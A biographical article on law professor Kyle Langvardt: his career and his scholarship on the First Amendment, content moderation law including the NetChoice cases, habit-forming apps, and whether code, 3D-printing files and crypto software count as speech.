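# Kyle Langvardt: career and writing on free speech, online platforms and AI

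## Education, legal practice and academic posts

Kyle Langvardt is a legal scholar at the University of Nebraska College of Law who writes about freedom of speech and the regulation of technology. He studies the First Amendment, the part of the US Constitution that forbids government to abridge the freedom of speech, and particularly what happens to it when much public discussion runs through a few companies' software. He often asks whose speech is at stake when a legislature tries to regulate how online platforms such as Facebook remove or promote what people post, and whether computer code and the output of algorithms are speech at all.

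Both questions bear on AI, because an American law about what software may produce is likely to be challenged in court on free speech grounds. In July 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI was suing to block a Minnesota law against "nudification" tools, which alter photographs to strip people of their clothes. Mike Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, criticized the tools but thought the law far too broad and "pretty clearly unconstitutional". A court in a case like this may have to decide whether making an image with AI is speech before it can weigh the state's reasons for banning it. Langvardt has been writing about that first step since 2015, when the dispute was over 3D printers.

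### Free speech law in brief

The First Amendment restricts governments, not private companies, so a user whose post Facebook deletes has no constitutional complaint. In an interview on Tech Refactored, a University of Nebraska podcast about law and technology, Langvardt said that legally, users have only "the rights that the platforms grant them". But a state law requiring Facebook to delete or keep certain posts is government action, so the company can challenge it in court with a free speech claim of its own.

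The court then has to decide whether the regulated activity counts as speech for First Amendment purposes, a question lawyers call coverage. Much of what people say and write does not count. Shiffrin, in *Qualified Absolutism, Categorical Balancing and New Categories*, cites most of securities law, antitrust law and the law of evidence, and adds that litigators keep challenging those boundaries. For example, the First Amendment does not protect a price-fixing deal that two executives make over the telephone.

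A court asks how strongly the Constitution protects an activity only if the activity is speech. If a law targets speech because of its content, the court usually applies strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show a compelling interest and to have chosen the least restrictive means of serving it. Governments usually fail this test. An ordinary business regulation needs little more than a rational purpose to survive in court, but the same regulation may be struck down once a judge accepts that the business is speaking.

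### From Earlham to Detroit

Langvardt graduated from Earlham College in Richmond, Indiana, in 2004 with a B.A. in philosophy, a minor in economics and highest honors. His first publication came out the same year, a co-written article criticizing the Supreme Court for upholding an act of Congress that extended existing copyrights. He received his law degree from the University of Chicago Law School in 2007. For two of his years there, he worked on the Civil Rights and Police Accountability Project in the school's legal aid clinic, investigating and preparing court filings in litigation over systematic police misconduct.

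Langvardt practiced law briefly, as an associate in the Chicago office of Locke Lord Bissell & Liddell from 2007 to 2009. According to his 2020 curriculum vitae, his work there was general and included trial and appellate documents on matters "from architectural copyright to bail bonds". He also represented a refugee from Darfur who was seeking asylum.

He began teaching at Indiana University's Kelley School of Business, where he became a visiting lecturer in August 2009 and a lecturer a year later. He taught the legal environment of business and a course on law and the arts there. In August 2012 he moved to the University of Detroit Mercy School of Law as an assistant professor. He became an associate professor in March 2015, received tenure in 2016 and won the school's James T. Barnes, Sr. Memorial Faculty Scholar Award in 2019. At Detroit Mercy he taught constitutional law, contracts,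 property and a First Amendment seminar on regulating online communications.

The University of Nebraska College of Law's faculty page lists eleven articles by Langvardt, the latest from 2019. Eight of them appeared between 2014 and 2019, during his years in Detroit. In the summer of 2020 he gave up his tenured post there for an assistant professorship without tenure at Nebraska.

### Early work on the Supreme Court

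Before 2015, Langvardt wrote mostly about how the Supreme Court reasons and little about technology. He began with *Citizens United v. FEC*, the 2010 decision in which five justices held that corporations and unions have a constitutional right to spend unlimited sums in elections, according to Archives of the Century's *Money, Politics, and the Constitution*. Langvardt wrote about the case twice in 2012. One article explained how the Court reached the decision using the "Overton window", the range of positions that people regard as respectable at a given time, which can shift to include a position that was once unthinkable. The other piece, remarks at a symposium in Charleston, attacked both the decision and two popular complaints about it. He argued that "money is not speech" and "corporations are not people" distracted from the decision's most dangerous flaws.

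"Money is not speech" is an argument about First Amendment coverage. Langvardt set it aside, which is a little surprising because within three years he was making coverage arguments of his own about computer code. Some defenders of *Citizens United* would reject his criticism from the start. The University of Virginia School of Law's *Citizens United Vindicates Fundamental First Amendment Principles* argues that more corporate and union speech is good because it means more debate about candidates, and that voters can tell a sound argument from empty talk. That defense answers the worry about corruptible voters better than it answers Langvardt's complaint, which was about the Court's reasoning.

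In 2014 he turned to religious speech by government, such as monuments and holiday displays on public land. The First Amendment also bars government from establishing a religion, and the Court had developed several tests for deciding when a display went too far. Langvardt argued that these tests did little to decide cases. He thought the justices were mostly making factual findings by comparing a display with what the majority culture regards as normal. If that is right, a nativity scene has an advantage over the symbols of a small or unfamiliar faith for reasons that no test openly states. The Court has since dropped much of that doctrine in favor of history and tradition, which makes the role of majority custom more explicit.

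The most ambitious of these pieces is *A Model of First Amendment Decisionmaking at a Divided Court* (2017). On November 5, 2016, three days before the presidential election and with a seat on the Court vacant, Langvardt gave a talk called "The First Amendment at a Progressive Court". By the following March, he had changed the title to "The First Amendment at a Divided Court".

In the article, Langvardt identifies four "methodological tenets" that he says had shaped the Court's free speech decisions since Justice Anthony Kennedy joined it in 1988. One is a preference for a small set of First Amendment rules over a large one. A conservative or a liberal judge might want a few broad rules, because they are predictable and hard to bend, or many narrow ones, because broadcasting and picketing are different things. Langvardt wrote that he was surprised to find that the Court's two blocs divided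 reliably on all four tenets. One or two appointments could therefore change the whole style of free speech law.

The free speech organization FIRE later counted 18 First Amendment decisions over three terms of a Court with six conservative and three liberal justices. Eleven were unanimous, and only two set all six conservatives against all three liberals. This suggests that bloc membership is now a weak guide to how a First Amendment case will come out. It does not refute Langvardt's model, because he was describing methods of reasoning on a more evenly split Court, and justices with different methods can agree on a result.

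### The research agenda of 2020

In the research statement attached to his 2020 curriculum vitae, Langvardt lists two interests: how law adapts to the social and economic changes that information technology brings, and the decades-long spread of First Amendment doctrine over "an ever-expanding field of public and private affairs". Most of his later work combines the two. In the podcast interview, he said his work on the First Amendment's expansion led him to court cases about computer code and 3D-printed weapons, whose free speech arguments he found "kind of crazy". Those cases led him to wonder what would happen when a legislature tried to limit the largest platforms' power over speech.

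In the statement, Langvardt groups his work under three questions. The first is what the information economy has done to the "marketplace of ideas", the old image of free speech as open competition among opinions. His articles on content moderation, the online public sphere and habit-forming apps fall under this question, as does *Checking Apex Platforms*, which he then called his primary work in progress. He argues that a platform capable of "planning at scale", for example by structuring whole markets, should count as a "nonstate regulator". He wants the elected branches to keep such platforms from displacing elected and judicial institutions and from encroaching on individual liberties in ways the Constitution would forbid to a government.

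Langvardt wanted courts to treat both purposes as compelling interests, which would meet one of the two requirements of strict scrutiny. The government would still have to show that it had chosen the least restrictive means. He also saw a risk of a spiral in which each effort to counter a platform's overreach leaves the state with new and dangerous powers.

In a related project, Langvardt considered the risk that platforms could tip elections. Facebook's published experiments had shown that the company could raise turnout and influence users' moods by adjusting what they saw. Langvardt granted that there was no evidence of any platform trying to tip an election, but thought the possible harm grave enough to justify safeguards. He presented *Checking Apex Platforms* in December 2019 at a workshop of the Federalist Society, the conservative lawyers' network. He is affiliated with its liberal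 counterpart, the American Constitution Society, whose *University of Nebraska College of Law* page lists him as a faculty adviser to the student chapter, a role he had also held in Detroit.

The statement's second question is "Is everything 'speech' now?" Langvardt objects to the trend of treating more and more activities as speech for two reasons. One is what critics call First Amendment Lochnerism, after *Lochner v. New York*, the 1905 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a limit on bakers' working hours in the name of liberty of contract. If selling, pricing and programming are all speech, judges gain a similar power to strike down ordinary business laws. His example is a New York statute on credit card surcharges that reached the Supreme Court in 2017 as a free speech case.

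The other prediction is that courts will dilute the doctrine. Courts that apply the First Amendment to everything will not apply strict scrutiny to everything, so they will weaken the doctrine, and political dissenters may then get the weaker protection. The two predictions conflict somewhat, since the more courts dilute the doctrine, the less business law they will strike down. Both can still happen in different cases, and a regulator or speaker could not easily know in advance which to expect.

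His articles on code and 3D printing apply this worry to software. The statement also describes a planned article, *Speech and Control*, in which Langvardt proposed to leave "control-oriented communications" outside the First Amendment. A supply chain, for instance, needs constant messages about stock and demand at every point. Those messages exist to make things certain, and they have no necessary connection with freedom as people usually understand it. He expected the idea to help with borderline cases such as computer code, platform management and behavioral nudges, but conceded that its application would be debatable. That seems right, because although a command to a machine clearly fits the category, a newspaper's front page is also partly an attempt to steer its readers.

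The last question, also raised in the 2017 article, is whether the foundations of First Amendment analysis are shifting. Langvardt expected at least one of the four tenets to give way, either because the Court's membership changed or because technology made the tenet obsolete, and he planned to write about the new era when it came.

### The Nebraska Governance and Technology Center

Langvardt moved to Nebraska as the university was starting a new research center, the Nebraska Governance and Technology Center, and he joined it as a faculty fellow. The university's Board of Regents had approved the center in February 2020. According to Magilton (2020), in *University launches innovative center to study how technology is governed*, the center was to work with the university's colleges of business, engineering and journalism on problems that arise when law and technology fail to align. Its founding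 director was Gus Hurwitz, a law professor and former antitrust lawyer at the US Department of Justice. Hurwitz reasoned that law had developed over centuries around technologies that changed slowly, while programmable ones can change fast.

Private donors funded the center. The Charles Koch Foundation gave $1.3 million for planning, and the Menard family, whose fortune comes from home improvement stores, gave $3.5 million over five years. The John S. and James L. Knight Foundation, which supports journalism, gave another $250,000. Hurwitz told Golbitz (2020), in *Nebraska Law Research Center Receives $250,000 Grant*, that journalism and media were "ground zero" for the regulatory problems the center meant to study.

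In Langvardt's version of the center's premise, technology is itself a form of governance. He argued that the design of a network or an app shapes how people behave, much as a law does, and that people who forget this begin to mistake design choices for facts of nature. He became a co-host of the center's podcast, and his teaching addresses the same theme. A one-credit course introduces law students to how computers and the Internet work, and then to the constitutional, administrative and antitrust law that applies to them. Another course, "Platforms: Speech and Media", covers incitement and hate speech, platforms' private rules, and the ways a state can influence what platforms do with users' posts.

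The center's main product bearing Langvardt's name is the book *Media and Society After Technological Disruption* (Langvardt and Hurwitz, 2024), which Cambridge University Press published and which is free to read online. It brings together sixteen scholars on trust in the media, defamation and privacy, content moderation, and how journalism can pay for itself. Langvardt wrote the introduction to the part on trusted communicators and a chapter on how to structure a subsidy for local journalism. In the *Acknowledgments*, the editors credit funding from the Knight Foundation and already refer to the center in the past tense.

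Hurwitz left for the University of Pennsylvania, and the Nebraska Governance and Technology Center later announced on its website that its programs and outreach had ended and that existing projects would finish by the end of 2025. The podcast remains as an archive. The law college still teaches technology law through its programs in national security and in space, cyber and telecommunications law.

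### Current title

Langvardt is a tenured associate professor. The University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *100 Nebraska faculty receive promotion, tenure* (2024) lists his promotion, so he earned tenure for the second time eight years after the first. In July 2026 the College of Law still listed him as an associate professor. It also called him "Schmid Professor for Excellence in Research", although its biography of him ties that award to the 2024–25 academic year. Lawfare, a site about law and national security for which he has written, has a *Kyle Langvardt* page that still gives two outdated titles, assistant professor and fellow of the center.

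## Online platforms: whose speech should the law protect?

In 2017 the Supreme Court struck down a North Carolina law that barred registered sex offenders from social networks. Justice Kennedy wrote for the Court that the internet, and social media in particular, had become the most important place for the exchange of views. Langvardt (2018), in *Regulating Online Content Moderation*, asked who controlled that place. Facebook had recently suspended the accounts of Rohingya groups that reported on ethnic cleansing in Myanmar, and of a man who posted a picture of a cat in a business suit. The company published only vague guidelines and kept its moderators' actual rulebook secret until someone leaked it.

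Langvardt concluded that a few companies now exercised a power to censor that only governments had held before. He wanted Congress to consider guaranteeing users' speech rights against these companies.

### Private censorship and public oversight

Langvardt used "censorship" to mean any selective deletion of speech by whoever governs a space, including deletions he approved of, such as taking down sexual images posted without consent. He accepted that platforms need a lot of it. Posting is easy, fast and often anonymous, so spam and abuse can drive other users away. For example, Chatroulette, a 2009 website that paired strangers for video chats, soon filled with exhibitionist men.

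Langvardt calculated that Facebook's 7,500 moderators, spending about ten seconds on each item, reviewed about five percent of everything posted. That figure is probably too high, since it assumes that all 7,500 were working every minute of the day, but no court could review even a fraction of that many items.

Langvardt considered four policies Congress could adopt: limit what platforms may remove, make them let users turn filters on and off, make them disclose their rules, or leave them alone. He found serious faults in all four and thought leaving platforms alone was the most dangerous. Letting users turn filters off would require exceptions for child pornography and other illegal material, and someone would have to police those exceptions. Disclosure would expose platforms to public pressure, but the public might well want unpopular speakers silenced.

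Langvardt worked out the legal limits in most detail. They would apply only to platforms with market power, perhaps with an exemption for those with fewer than fifty million registered users. He reasoned that a forum for Fender Telecaster owners that bans talk of politics is choosing whom to associate with, whereas Facebook tries to attract everyone. The statute would forbid dominant platforms to interfere with users' constitutional freedoms, in roughly those words, but would not punish individual mistakes. A platform would avoid liability if it kept clear policies, followed them in good faith and made reasonable efforts to correct obvious errors. Judges would settle the major questions of principle, and an agency would test the filtering algorithms on difficult posts.

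Langvardt called such regulation "a disturbing and unfamiliar expansion of governmental power into the private sphere". He thought it justified partly because the existing system also invites government abuse. Officials who want a post removed can informally pressure a handful of executives, and no constitutional rule clearly applies to what the executives then do. But an agency that periodically renews a platform's legal protection could put even more pressure on it. Langvardt recognized the danger of political misuse and relied on judicial review to contain it, though a platform awaiting renewal might give in before the matter reached a court.

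He also doubted that such a law would survive. Platforms would compare their moderation to a newspaper's editing, and current doctrine would favor them. He did not think the states could act in Congress's place either. Section 230, a 1996 federal law, protects platforms from liability for most of what users post and for removing material in good faith, and he expected it to override state laws against excessive moderation. Florida and Texas passed such laws three years later.

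### Advertising and habit-forming design

In *A New Deal for the Online Public Sphere* (2019), Langvardt blamed false news and polarization mostly on the platforms' dependence on advertising. American free speech law assumes that people can answer bad speech with better speech. In his 2020 research statement, Langvardt wrote that the demands of the advertising model had substantially weakened this remedy, so the public now turns to private censorship as a first line of defense. He therefore preferred structural changes that would let public debate correct itself again. His diagnosis is plausible but hard to test, because nearly all the largest social platforms sell advertising, which leaves little to compare them with.

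Advertising also rewards a company for keeping people on its app. Langvardt (2019), in *Regulating Habit-Forming Technology*, compared app developers to slot machine designers, who try to maximize a player's "time on device". He put phone use at about five hours a day, more than most users wanted, and wrote that a substantial minority developed problems resembling compulsive gambling. The Regulatory Review's *Put the Phone Down* (2019) describes the remedies he proposed. Regulators could require apps to warn users about "streaks", which reward daily use, or to show them how long they had been logged in. They could also require default time limits, ban bright red notification badges, or cap a user's spending on habit-forming products at, say, $100 a month.

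Langvardt thought it was unclear whether these rules would survive a free speech challenge, since courts widely treat software as expression. He argued that well-drafted rules would restrict companies' expression very little and might improve online speech by reducing distraction. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a blog written mostly by law professors, argues instead that the First Amendment protects features such as infinite scrolling, which most people probably enjoy, and that general talk of addiction and dopamine cannot justify restricting them.

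A spending cap or a ban on red notification badges barely affects anyone's message, while a rule about which videos an app recommends comes close to regulating content. Langvardt's own reasons for regulating design could also make the rules harder to defend in court. He hoped that less compulsive apps would weaken what he called "angry tribal politics", but if a government defended a design rule by promising better political discussion, the rule would look like a regulation of speech.

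### The user-centered approach

By 2020 Langvardt was proposing to change free speech doctrine, which he had earlier treated mainly as an obstacle to legislation. *Platform Speech Governance and the First Amendment* (Langvardt, 2020) opened The Digital Social Contract, a series of papers at Lawfare. A podcast interview about the paper, *Kyle Langvardt on Platform Speech and the First Amendment* (Rozenshtein, Langvardt and Patja, 2020), came out the next day. The interviewer, Alan Rozenshtein of the University of Minnesota Law School, later became Langvardt's co-author.

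The paper criticizes the comparison of platforms to newspapers. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that required newspapers to print replies from political candidates they had criticized. If Facebook's choice of posts is the same kind of editing, a law that interferes with it is equally suspect. Langvardt thought it absurd that this reasoning would turn a guarantee of free speech into "a mandate for a small number of corporate heads to rule public discourse".

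His objection is mainly about scale, as he explained in an article for the first issue of the *Journal of Free Speech Law*. According to the abstract in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Kyle Langvardt, "Can the First Amendment Scale?"*, leaving editors alone promotes free speech when they handle a newspaper's worth of material, but concentrates unchecked power over speech when a company handles millions of other people's posts a day.

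Langvardt proposes a replacement test for laws about the dominant platforms' content policies. A court would decide whether such a law violates the First Amendment by examining its downstream effects on users' speech. Whether the platform is speaking would no longer decide the case.

He conceded that this would take considerable legal invention. Traditional doctrine rests on the assumption that public debate regulates itself, and he thought viral, advertising-driven platforms had undermined that assumption. At worst, courts would have to decide how far to weaken the First Amendment's guarantees. This concession is awkward because he had spent years warning that treating software as speech would dilute free speech law. He also saw a better possibility, in which regulators would slow down online speech regardless of its content and so reduce the need for censorship.

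### A viewpoint rule under both tests

A 2021 Texas law shows how the tests differ. It forbids large social media platforms to "censor" users based on viewpoint, and it defines censorship to include making a post less visible or refusing to place advertising beside it.

Under the newspaper test, a court asks whether choosing posts for a feed is editorial activity. If it is, Texas is overriding a speaker's choices about its own publication and needs a very good reason. Making debate more balanced is not a good enough reason, because the Supreme Court said in a 1976 campaign finance case that restricting some speakers to amplify others was "wholly foreign to the First Amendment". In that case the platforms win, and the court does not need to ask whether the law would help or hurt the people who post.

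The user-centered test starts with what a platform would do to comply. In *The platforms should win the NetChoice content moderation cases—but narrowly*, Langvardt and Rozenshtein take the example of a platform that carries news about an incident of ethnic violence. Texas would require it to give equal treatment to posts denying that the incident happened and posts celebrating it, and to keep running advertisements next to both, which advertisers would hate. But the platform could obey the law by removing all discussion of the incident, true or false, because that is neutral between viewpoints. Langvardt and Rozenshtein expect a profit-seeking company to do so in most cases. They point to Canada, where Meta blocked news articles altogether in response to a law that made platforms pay for links to news. The Texas law fails the test because it would suppress the user speech it was meant to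 protect.

The Texas law fails both tests, but a revised version might stand under the user-centered theory if it let platforms remove apparent lies and the kinds of content that reliably drive away revenue, and required more than a single lapse before anyone could sue. Under the newspaper theory, the state would still be interfering with editing.

The test requires judges to predict corporate behavior, which they may do badly. An exception for content that threatens revenue could also leave the rule with little effect, since platforms remove most lawful but offensive posts for roughly that reason.

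### The case for a narrow win

Langvardt and Rozenshtein published that analysis in February 2024, shortly before the Supreme Court heard challenges to the Texas law and a similar one from Florida. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, brought both challenges. Langvardt and Rozenshtein wanted NetChoice to win, but they did not want the Court to accept its claim that platforms are like newspapers, because that could rule out better laws later. They were equally wary of two Republican members of the Federal Communications Commission, Brendan Carr and Nathan Simington, who defended the states' power to forbid discrimination by platforms but offered no limit on it.

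Texas's enforcement rules bothered them almost as much as the viewpoint rule. One violation was enough for a lawsuit, and only users could recover legal fees if they won. After one platform defeated a claim, others could still have to fight the identical claim from scratch, but a platform that lost once could be bound by that loss in later cases. These rules gave companies more reason to avoid controversial subjects.

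Florida's law would have harmed users by filling their feeds with unwanted posts. During a campaign, platforms could not raise or lower the visibility of anything posted "by or about" a candidate. Read literally, this rule stopped platforms from honoring a user's decision to block a candidate and let anyone who registered to run flood the site. The law also protected "journalistic enterprises" but defined them by size alone, and a federal appeals court noted that Pornhub would qualify. Langvardt and Rozenshtein suggested protecting candidates' own posts but not everything about them, letting platforms remove bots, and perhaps limiting how much protected material could appear in anyone's feed.

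### What Moody v. NetChoice decided

One appeals court had upheld the Texas law, and another had ruled against Florida's. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts, disappointing people who wanted a final answer.

The holding concerns facial challenges, lawsuits that try to strike down a whole law. In a free speech case, the challenger must show that a substantial number of the law's applications are unconstitutional relative to its legitimate ones. Langvardt and Rozenshtein (2024), in *Moody v. NetChoice is a Blow to Silicon Valley’s Litigation Strategy*, explain that NetChoice and the lower courts had argued almost entirely about the public news feeds of the largest platforms. Nobody had worked out whether the laws also covered Gmail, WhatsApp messages or Etsy, or whether covering them would be constitutional.

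Beyond that holding, a majority endorsed much of NetChoice's argument. Justice Kagan's opinion treated curating a public feed as protected editorial discretion and indicated that the Texas law should fail when applied to the large platforms' feeds. Justice Alito called this part "nonbinding dicta", meaning remarks that were unnecessary to the decision and that lower courts need not follow. Justice Barrett joined the majority but wondered whether every automated feed deserves the same protection.

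Langvardt and Rozenshtein thought the procedural ruling would hurt technology companies more than most people realized. A company can still bring an as-applied challenge, which attacks one use of a law, but a win covers only the feature the court examined. Companies that constantly redesign their products may have to litigate again after each redesign. They also expected the ruling to lead to better law, because courts that see only a statute's worst hypothetical uses seldom learn what governments can do.

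The article's subtitle prematurely announced that the era of overbroad facial challenges was over. Langvardt and Rozenshtein reported that a district court had just sided with NetChoice in a facial challenge to Mississippi's age verification law, while another had rejected a challenge to a state rule on how advertising platforms pass along a tax. Slower litigation can also harm users under their own theory. If Texas's law pushes platforms to delete whole subjects, users lose that material for as long as the law stays in force while companies contest it one feature at a time.

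### The dispute over editorial discretion

The Supreme Court left enough questions open in *Moody* that both sides can claim the decision supports them. According to *First Amendment Inversion*, in the *Texas Law Review*, the Court "turned away" the platforms' lawsuit. According to Reason's *Content Moderation and the First Amendment*, the Court "squarely" stated that a platform's algorithmic ranking is speech.

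The case for editorial discretion rests largely on distrust of government, since a state allowed to adjust a platform's mix of posts for users' benefit could also adjust it for its own. Boulton (2025), in *Part II*, describes efforts by federal agencies and states to treat content moderation as an antitrust or consumer protection problem, and argues that the First Amendment protects it as expression. The law professor Eric Goldman opposed even compulsory disclosure, the mildest intervention on Langvardt's 2018 list. His brief in *Moody* supported NetChoice's challenge to the rules that would make platforms explain their editorial decisions. Chemerinsky and Chemerinsky (2023), in *Misguided Federalism*, add that Section 230 and other federal laws override almost all state regulation of this kind, even where it is constitutional. Langvardt had said much the same about Section 230 in 2018.

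He and Rozenshtein answered in *Beyond the Editorial Analogy*, the title of both a short piece in *Communications of the ACM* (2024) and a full article in the *Journal of Free Speech Law* (2025). The Regulatory Review's *A New Approach to Understanding Content Moderation* (2025) sets out the longer argument. They say the only binding part of *Moody* is its instruction to the lower courts to look again, so judges can still drop the comparison with editors. They also think the comparison is too crude, because removing a post, banning a user and promoting a video are different acts that need not all be expression in the same sense.

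The point about dicta is correct but will have limited effect in practice, because a lower court judge who ignores what a Supreme Court majority has just written about the law in dispute is likely to be reversed. The argument about variety is stronger, and other scholars share some of it. An earlier essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute urged courts to rely less on analogy and more on the reasons for protecting speech. A 2025 post on Balkinization, a constitutional law blog, observes that platform owners can both speak and govern what other people say, which a doctrine built around government and citizen handles poorly.

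Langvardt and Rozenshtein want courts to weigh a law's burden on expression against the government's reasons for it, case by case, instead of relying on the analogy. Platforms, users and the listening public all have interests that count. A small site devoted to one cause has a stronger claim to choose its content than a giant platform that presents itself as a public square. Users need access to the places where people now talk, and listeners have an interest in avoiding hate speech and disinformation that crowd out better material.

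This is less radical than the 2020 test, under which effects on users decided the case. The University of Nebraska College of Law's *Langvardt’s article published in Journal of Free Speech Law* (2025) still describes the advice as judging regulation by its practical effects on users' communications, but platforms' own interest now counts too. The listener's interest could also justify quite heavy regulation. In 2018 Langvardt warned that people who can filter out everything unwelcome lose a useful "inoculant" against closed-mindedness.

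### Do the 2018 and 2024 positions fit together?

Langvardt called for a law against excessive moderation in 2018 and later asked the Supreme Court to strike down two such laws, but he was consistent about how a law should be designed. The statute he sketched would have come from Congress, judged policies instead of single decisions, and protected platforms that made honest mistakes. One of the two laws he opposed, from Texas, was a state law that let a user sue over one removed post.

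In *Platform Federalism*, Monteiro (2026) agrees that neutrality rules hurt the users they are supposed to protect, in Monteiro's view because they leave platforms unable to govern at all. Monteiro also criticizes laws that impose procedures and reporting duties, because they regulate how platforms rule but leave them in charge. That criticism partly applies to Langvardt's 2018 safe harbor, since Facebook would still write its own policies, though an agency would check them.

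Langvardt's 2018 and 2024 positions are harder to reconcile on which speakers deserve protection. In 2018 he complained that moderation based on offensiveness suits the market but most burdens people with marginal or unpopular views, whom free speech law has usually tried hardest to protect. In 2024 he and Rozenshtein wanted any neutrality law to let platforms remove marginal content that reliably threatens their revenue. In one of his 2018 examples, Facebook removed a post by the Black Lives Matter activist Didi Delgado that called all white people racist, but left up a congressman's call to kill radicalized Islamic suspects. Under the 2024 exception, Facebook might defend that choice by showing that posts like Delgado's drove away advertisers and posts like the congressman's did not.

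## Code, algorithms and generative AI: what counts as speech?

In May 2013 the US State Department demanded that Cody Wilson, a law student at the University of Texas, remove ten files from his website. The files were digital blueprints for weapons and weapon parts, including a plastic pistol that anyone with a 3D printer could make at home. The department cited export rules that require official permission to send technical data about weapons abroad. Wilson complied, but joked on Twitter that "some shapes are more dangerous than others".

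The joke contains a legal argument that if a blueprint is information and sharing information is speech, the State Department was censoring Wilson. In *The Replicator and the First Amendment*, Langvardt (2014; dated 2015 in his curriculum vitae) asked where that argument would lead once people could print most of what they now buy.

### If every blueprint is speech

A common kind of 3D-printing file describes an object's surface as a set of triangles and lists the coordinates of their corners. A reader with pen and paper could work out from such a list that the object is a four-sided pyramid. A simple bottle takes 1,240 triangles, and almost nobody could read that file without a computer.

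The argument that such files are speech draws on *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011). Vermont had restricted the sale of pharmacy records to drug companies, which used them to tailor sales pitches to individual doctors. The Supreme Court struck the law down and wrote that creating and sharing information is speech.

Langvardt applied this idea to printable goods. A rule that restricts files for guns but not files for salt shakers depends on what the file contains, so on the broadest reading of *Sorrell* it discriminates by content and faces strict scrutiny. The government might still win on guns, where safety is at stake, but he thought it would usually lose on ordinary economic rules.

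Licensing would be even harder to defend. Courts presume that a "prior restraint", a requirement to get official permission before publishing, is unconstitutional. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies designs for airplane parts, and the Environmental Protection Agency licenses pesticides. If manufacturers sold those products as files, each approval would look like permission to publish. Regulators could not inspect the finished goods instead, because people would make them at home.

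The result would be a constitutional freedom to manufacture, a modern counterpart to *Lochner*. Langvardt expected judges to prevent this by agreeing that the files were speech and then spending years inventing exceptions.

Some scholars welcomed part of this result. In *New Article*, a blog post announcing a law review article on 3D-printed guns, Blackman (2014) wrote that many proposed rules on 3D printers would violate the First and Second Amendments. Langvardt quoted the article's claim that gun files are "nothing more than information" and replied that this is true only in the sense that humans are nothing more than animals.

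### Speech as an act

The best reply to Langvardt is that code does convey ideas. In the 1990s, academics challenged the State Department's control over encryption software, which scrambles messages so outsiders cannot read them. They wanted to publish source code, the version of a program that people write and read, because it was the most precise way to explain their methods to colleagues. One judge found no meaningful difference between a programming language and German or French. A later court compared source code to a musical score, which musicians can read even though most people cannot.

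Langvardt accepted most of this. He even rejected the two usual reasons for leaving code outside the First Amendment, that few people understand it and that it makes a machine do something. The First Amendment covers Jackson Pollock's paintings, though few people understand them in any precise way. Money and loudspeaker trucks are useful objects too, and using them to communicate can raise a free speech question.

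Langvardt argued that code is not speech merely because people sometimes speak through it. Borrowing from the lawyer Lee Tien, he treated speech as something a person does, not something an object can contain. For example, a book is not speech when someone uses it as a doorstop.

Langvardt compared Wilson with an imaginary gun collector. Wilson published his files to show that gun control could not work against the internet, and the public understood him. The pistol shot badly and, according to federal officials, was liable to break apart. Langvardt thought a court should take Wilson's claim seriously and apply intermediate scrutiny, under which the government must have an important purpose and its rule must not burden much more speech than necessary. The Supreme Court applied a similar test in 1968 to a man who had burned his draft card in protest, and ruled against him. The collector downloads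 a gun file only to own the gun and is not communicating anything to anyone, so a judge can dismiss his free speech claim as frivolous.

A seller could try to appear to share Wilson's expressive purpose by adding a political message. Wilson's own site for a time linked to Milton's *Areopagitica*, the seventeenth-century defense of a free press, as its manifesto. But even if the message persuaded a court, the court would apply only intermediate scrutiny, which the government can often satisfy. Langvardt's approach is riskier for a programmer who posts useful code without comment. If officials dislike the code and restrict it, the programmer has to prove an expressive purpose before the First Amendment applies, whereas a rule covering all code would at least require the government to justify the restriction.

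### How courts weaken the test

*The Replicator* describes what would happen if courts applied the strictest rules to code. In *The Doctrinal Toll of Information as Speech* (2016), Langvardt predicted that courts would instead relax the rules, and that the weaker protection would eventually extend to ordinary speech. He later repeated this prediction in his research statement.

His example of a relaxed test is one that courts first applied to pornography. In 1986 the Supreme Court upheld a zoning rule for theaters that showed adult films. The rule plainly depended on the films' content, but the Court treated it as neutral because the city said it was concerned about "secondary effects" such as prostitution and falling property values. Judges later adapted this reasoning to software. They said that a rule aimed at what a program does, rather than what it expresses, needs to pass only intermediate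 scrutiny.

That could hurt core speech. For example, a government that wanted to stop reports about a failing bank could say that it objected only to the panic that followed.

Judges also have a reason to keep accepting that code is speech and then ruling for the government. According to *The Replicator*, a judge who dismisses a speech claim as frivolous invites an aggressive appeal, while this approach produces the same result and looks more even-handed.

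According to Langvardt's curriculum vitae, a 2017 *Harvard Law Review* note on the 3D-printed gun litigation cited both articles "extensively, and favorably". In 2014 Langvardt had thought Wilson was unlikely to sue, but Wilson's organization later brought that litigation against the State Department. A federal trial court and then an appeals court refused to block the export rules. The department settled in 2018, after a change of administration.

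### Cryptocurrency

In *Crypto's First Amendment Hustle*, published in the *Yale Journal of Law & Technology* in 2023, Langvardt argues that the cryptocurrency industry promised software no government could control and, when that failed, sought constitutional protection. The promise failed because most people do not want to manage their own digital coins. They use central exchanges, which governments can regulate like other financial businesses.

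One attorney objected to New York's two-year moratorium on "proof-of-work" mining, the computing method that secures Bitcoin's records. He argued that the state was discriminating by content because it burdened people who process one kind of data and spared those who process another. Langvardt answered that nobody sees a ban on a mining method as censorship the way they would a special tax on forbidden books.

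Langvardt then reviewed the cases industry lawyers cite. The most important is *Bernstein*, in which a graduate student wanted to present an encryption method abroad along with its source code. In 1999, a federal appeals court struck down the requirement that he get permission because the government was deliberately holding back a science. The court stressed that it was not calling all software expressive, and it withdrew the opinion when it agreed to rehear the case. Langvardt found no other case in which a court had applied strict scrutiny to a regulation of code.

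He counted nine such challenges that courts had decided on the merits or at a similarly advanced stage since 2000, and the government had won all nine. Judges upheld rules against software that breaks copy protection and against exporting a nuclear reactor simulator to Iran. They also refused to block a Delaware law on files for 3D-printed guns.

These cases support half of the 2016 prediction, since courts do call code speech and then apply a weaker test. They provide little evidence about whether the weaker test spreads to other kinds of speech, because they are all about software. To show that it does, Langvardt would need decisions in which judges relied on software cases to uphold limits on books, protests or news.

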